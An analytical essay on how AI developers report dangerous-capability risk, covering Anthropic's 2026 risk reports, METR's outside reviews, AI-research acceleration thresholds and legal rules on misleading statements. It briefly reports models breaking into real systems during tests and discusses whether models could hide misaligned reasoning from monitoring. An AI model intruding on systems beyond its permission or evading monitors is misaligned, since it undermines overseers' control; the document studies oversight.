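A developer can also lose credibility by wrongly saying that a model is safe. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied both kinds of error in tornado warnings in *False Alarms and Missed Events*. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, missed tornadoes as well as false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to later warnings. In LeClerc's main salting experiment, the program with a 40% threshold had the fewest false alarms but failed to recommend salting on 11 of the 18 nights that froze. Its advice influenced people's decisions no more than no advice did.

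For a rational reader, a failed reassurance should damage a developer's credibility far more than a false alarm. Suppose a developer reports a 1% chance that its model is dangerous. The reader thinks the developer is equally likely to be honest or to habitually understate risk, in which case 20% of the models it rates at 1% are dangerous. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the reader's estimate of the chance that the developer is honest falls from 50% to about 5%. In the earlier example, one false alarm after a reported risk of 19% lowers that estimate only to 45%. It would take 16 confirmed false alarms in a row to reduce trust as much as one failed reassurance does.

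The public is also more likely to hear about failed reassurances, because an attack that uses a supposedly safe model may make the news, while an unnecessary warning is usually forgotten. Outside reviewers such as METR have also begun to look for understatements. A company that wants lasting trust therefore has more to lose by understating a danger than by exaggerating it, unless it flags nearly everything, like the program that recommended salt on 56 nights out of 60.

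People inside the company may feel pressure not to warn. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including AI researchers, local policymakers and legal experts. The studies found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expect to be blamed if nothing happens. They were more reluctant when nobody else was giving the warning and when the risk was speculative. A tester with a worrying result from a small trial is in this position. The studies measured people's fears about giving warnings and don't show that audiences would stop believing them, but the fear alone can keep a warning out of a report. Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously. A developer could do this by having each tester privately write down a probability before the executives choose the label.

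## Which way developers' reports lean, and who can correct them

If developers' reports usually made models look safer than they are, deliberately leaning toward danger might make the reports more accurate. Many reports from 2025 did make models look safer than they were. Reports from 2026 are harder to classify. In the most detailed of them, Anthropic leaned toward danger on one subject and toward reassurance on another.

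### Reassurance without an argument

In spring 2025 the leading developers published some strong results on dangerous tasks and concluded that their models were safe enough, mostly without explaining why. OpenAI gave o3 four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI thought the test was nearing its ceiling, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold, without explaining how the scores led to that conclusion or what score would have changed it.

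Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably get someone through the hardest steps of making a weapon, but the only results it published came from six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its threshold for biological weapons and published many scores, but did not make clear which of them it based that judgment on.

The cyber results also came without a stated threshold for danger. OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI judged that this did not show a dangerous level of capability but didn't say what score would. Google DeepMind didn't either, though its models scored low enough to make its conclusion believable.

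The developers may well have been right about biology, even though the argument for their conclusion was missing. The laboratory trial with 153 novices later found that mid-2025 models gave little measurable help.

How developers tested their models gives a better idea of which way their reports erred. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic recorded a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already scored the older model at 0.51. Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable, but its score for the older model differed from METR's by ten times as much as its scores for the two models differed from each other. Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, allowing one attempt per task. When Google DeepMind later allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

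Both errors made a model look weaker than it was, which supports leaning toward the worst case. But no standard margin would have corrected them, since one score was too low by a factor of about 2.4 and the other by almost 5.

### Sixteen members of staff

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its current policy, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low" because it thought Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all the work required for research in an important field. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff.

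Sixteen answers can't establish much. Even if all had been "no", the usual 95% upper limit on the share of similar staff who would have said "yes" would be about 17% (1 − 0.05^(1/16)).

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating. METR objected to the survey's size, coarse answer options and framing, and its earlier research had shown that people's answers to such questions can be badly calibrated. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument covered only full automation, although AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it.

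METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field since its release. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The February rating was therefore overconfident but not wrong, and a neutral report would have given the same rating and stated that the evidence was thin.

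Another of February's ratings did turn out to be too low. Anthropic had called the risk that its models would help someone make known biological or chemical weapons "very low but not negligible", partly because classifiers blocked dangerous answers. In August, the company disclosed that for 11 months the classifiers had not been running on its contractors' exchanges with the models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic then raised the rating to "low". The mistake was about the safeguards, so a more pessimistic reading of the capability tests would not have revealed it.

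### One step above the argument

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July 15, including Model 2, which is unreleased and somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The report's longest argument is about misalignment, which roughly means a model acting on aims that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

Anthropic divided the danger into misalignment it knew about, unknown misalignment that would show up almost everywhere, and unknown misalignment that would show up only in particular circumstances. For each part, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would do, times the fraction of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop. Anthropic could not put numbers on most of these factors, so it argued in words that each product was small, partly because its models were poor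 at hiding their reasoning and would probably reveal any misalignment.

According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" out of caution. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, including its own models breaking into real systems during tests.

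This report is conservative in the accounting sense, and unusually honest. Anthropic published the rating its arguments supported, the rating it chose, and the reason for the difference, so a reader who disagrees with the adjustment can undo it. But Anthropic attached no probability to "low" or "very low", so readers can't tell how large the adjustment was.

It may not have been a lean. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a model that someone has sabotaged in training, as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not have been "very low". Mowshowitz would have been inclined to say "medium", partly because Anthropic's argument relied on noticing trouble early. The company had discovered its models' intrusions only when it reviewed old test runs after a similar incident at OpenAI.

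Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the same argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and agreed that the risk was low. But their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

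The rating that Anthropic presented as cautious therefore matched outside reviewers' best guess. The company's arguments were somewhat too optimistic, and its margin roughly offset the optimism. Supporters of a deliberate lean can fairly cite this as evidence. But Anthropic could not have known that one step was the right correction, and it leaned the other way in the next chapter.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

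Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which the company rewrote in July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company can reach it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of progress to double, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the old rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more.

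Anthropic worries most about a runaway in which AI improves AI so quickly that a single year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale. The doubling would not do such harm by itself, but Anthropic treats it as an early warning that the runaway might have started.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

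Anthropic's leading indicators are meant to detect a change before benchmark scores do. METR calculated from the private figures that one of these indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about the wording. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. Suppose, generously, that we could be 90% confident that the estimate was within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure. If the estimate is centered on 1.97, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 46%. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably a little high. If the center should be 1.8, the chance falls to about 25%. A safety team that acts when the chance is above 4.8%, like the one in the novice trial, would have acted in either case, but a member of the public would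 have taken "not yet" to mean that the figure was below 2.

The sentence was true of the central estimate, so Anthropic did not lean by distorting a number. But the sentence was misleading in the same way as the bare best estimate in the novice trial, because it left out the uncertainty, which was the important information. With the estimate so close to the line, that omission made the report more reassuring.

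The company had something to gain from the reassuring version. Its policy lists projects it plans to finish by the time it reaches the threshold, including far stronger security and logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for threats from insiders and the models themselves. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to finishing all of them. Nothing in the published record shows that this affected the wording, but Watts's theory of accounting conservatism is about this kind of incentive.

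METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so the understatement didn't hide an imminent disaster. The reviewers also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, though Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not. But an early warning is meant to give people time, so it matters a great deal whether a developer reports that its models may already have crossed the threshold or that they haven't yet.

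### From below 2 to met

METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of work between August and October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team used internal scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 people. The team did not try out the unreleased models itself.

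Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with clear goals. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, and the answer depends heavily on how one analyzes it:

| Analysis of the benchmark scores | Speed-up |
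|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 |

Brinsa notes that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The interval in the main analysis therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 might also make the later increase look larger than it was. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

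METR was confident that faster growth in computing didn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If we simply split the increase that way, progress was 2 times the old pace with AI's extra help and would have been about 1.2 times without it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a model to train.

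METR published its estimate with the range and the reasons for doubt, much as a neutral report should, but the range soon got lost. AP (2026) summarized the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which is fair but leaves out that the figure could be 1.3 times.

Anthropic's statements changed quickly that autumn, partly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to file a prospectus describing its business and risks.

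| Date (2026) | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Speed-up "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| November 2 | First amendment to the prospectus | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, but the assessment is uncertain |
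| November 10 | Second amendment | Threshold met |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and most of the November wording comes from Zinner. "Less than 2" and "at least 1.5" are both true of 1.97, but readers who saw only the first would form quite a different impression from readers who saw only the second.

On November 10 Anthropic said it had based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not rely on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. The rule makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is months old, and a company that waited for proof would always decide too late.

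Others thought the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra (2026) had reached that view from the public documents four days earlier, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The November decision is close to what the third position recommends, except that Anthropic published it without an estimate. Zinner notes that the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Readers therefore could not tell how far Anthropic's estimate had moved since August.

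In a prospectus, faster research is both a risk that investors should know about and a reason to buy the shares.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The removed material included forecasts of how future models would perform and METR's analysis of what might slow progress.

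Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. But McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

That reason is serious and more than commercial, because if the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, publishing a way to speed it up could make things worse. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

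However, that reason doesn't justify the August wording, because a competitor learns nothing useful from the words "plausibly more than 2". Anthropic let METR publish that part of the private version in November, along with the figure of 1.97. The company could have protected its methods and still told the public how close the estimate was to the threshold.

### Reviewers with access

Only someone who had read both versions could have found the difference. This is the best evidence so far that outside reviewers can correct a lean. Someone who had read only the public report could have suspected that "not yet" concealed a near miss, but couldn't have confirmed it.

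METR's access and freedom varied a good deal between reviews. For the February report, it saw some non-public material and sent its criticisms to Anthropic, expecting the company to revise the public text in response. For the August review of the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing and no conclusion changed. But examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had far more data for the assessment of research speed, though it could publish much less of it.

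A reviewer with more access may therefore be able to publish less of what it sees. METR partly addressed this by agreeing in advance that it could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any important finding depended on the missing material. Readers then know whether something was withheld, as Milgrom's skeptical buyers needed to know before they could draw any conclusion from a seller's silence.

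Delay is harder to fix. Anthropic's August report described the situation on July 15, and METR published its correction on November 5, 113 days later. If progress was running at twice the old pace, those 113 days brought as much progress as more than seven months used to. Five days after METR wrote that the July models might have crossed the threshold, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold anyway. The correction came in time to inform the next report, but too late for anyone who had made plans in August.

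Reviews also happen only if someone asks for them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Anthropic did include Claude's review of the misalignment argument. Claude raised some sensible doubts, but it was reviewing an argument that models like itself are safe.

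METR's corrections have all pointed toward greater risk. It has told Anthropic that a reassuring claim lacked evidence, that a speed-up looked larger than stated, and that monitoring looked weaker than stated. METR is a safety organization, so it looks for understated danger, and nobody with similar access has the job of looking for exaggeration. If developers began to overstate risks to impress customers, the current reviewers might be slow to object.

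Most of the documented errors of 2026 are Anthropic's because Anthropic published long reports and let outsiders read the private versions. Mowshowitz criticizes the August report at length, but he begins by thanking the company for revealing so much that it could have kept quiet. A developer that publishes only two paragraphs gives reviewers much less to check. The evidence that reports lean toward reassurance therefore comes mainly from one of the more open companies, and it gives little idea of what a reviewer would find at a closed one.

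### California's rule on misleading statements

Developers risk court fines for misleading reports, as well as embarrassment from reviewers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks.

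The ban applies equally to overstatement and understatement, so a developer would break it by inventing a danger to attract customers or by hiding one to avoid delay. But the law exempts any statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

The exemption probably protects most cautious overstatements. For example, it would probably protect the developer in the novice trial for announcing that it cannot rule out an uplift above 3, because the developer believes this and a 19% chance makes the belief reasonable. A developer would be harder to defend if its executives published the same sentence after its testers had put the chance at 0.1%. The exemption also protects honest optimism, so a developer can lean moderately in either direction without much legal risk. A developer that publishes its estimate and its margin hardly needs the exemption, because readers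 can see the lean and aren't misled by it.

The rule would be hard to apply to a statement like "Not yet by a factor of 2." SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident has to involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The pace of research isn't obviously any of these. The ban on misleading people about a safety framework fits better, since the statement concerned a threshold in Anthropic's policy. The company could answer that its central estimate was below 2, but a critic could reply that it had also written, in the version the public didn't see, that exceeding 2 was plausible.

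The same term can also mean different things in the statute and in a company's report. In a February footnote, Anthropic said that it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and that it addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people would count under the law but might not be included in the risk report's "very low" estimate.

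SB 53 allows developers to redact the documents it requires in order to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The state could compare the public and full versions years later. The act also protects employees who report violations, who are often the only people who have seen both versions. But it does not require an outside audit, only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

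### Customers and investors

Federal consumer law is older and broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which it defines as claims or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive, and the law has no general exemption for good faith. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

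This law too applies whether a developer overstates or understates a danger. The FTC has pursued companies for exaggerating what AI can do. DoNotPay, for example, advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. A developer that told security companies its model was dangerously good at finding software flaws, without evidence, could face a similar complaint. So could one that told parents its chatbot was safe when its own tests suggested otherwise. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations.

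This law covers only claims that affect consumers' choices, and few people choose a chatbot by its score on a virology test. Consumer law was not written for the many statements in a risk report that matter a great deal to governments but hardly at all to customers.

Investors care about more of what Anthropic reports, and its prospectus brings the company under stricter rules. If a prospectus misstates an important fact, or omits one needed to keep it from being misleading, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it intended to deceive them. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits facts that a reasonable investor would expect to hear about how it formed the opinion. A company that wrote "we believe the speed-up is below 2" in a prospectus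 could therefore be sued for not disclosing that its own staff thought a higher figure plausible.

These rules are less even-handed in practice. Buyers can recover money under the prospectus rules only if the shares lose value, so a company that exaggerates its risks and sells its shares cheaply has little to fear from them. That is one reason prospectuses contain so many warnings. The general ban on securities fraud also protects sellers. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders who had sold before a merger was announced sued the company for denying that it was in merger talks. But private plaintiffs suing under the ban have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The SEC does not always have to show this. Microsoft, for example, settled with the SEC over reserves that had made its income look too low.

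Securities law does discourage one kind of vague caution. In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a warning can mislead investors if it presents a risk as only possible when the harm has already happened. Anthropic's first filing, on October 26, warned that the company "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its research until after it had occurred. A week later, the company added that it had failed to do so in the past. Zinner's comparison of the filings doesn't explain what prompted the change.
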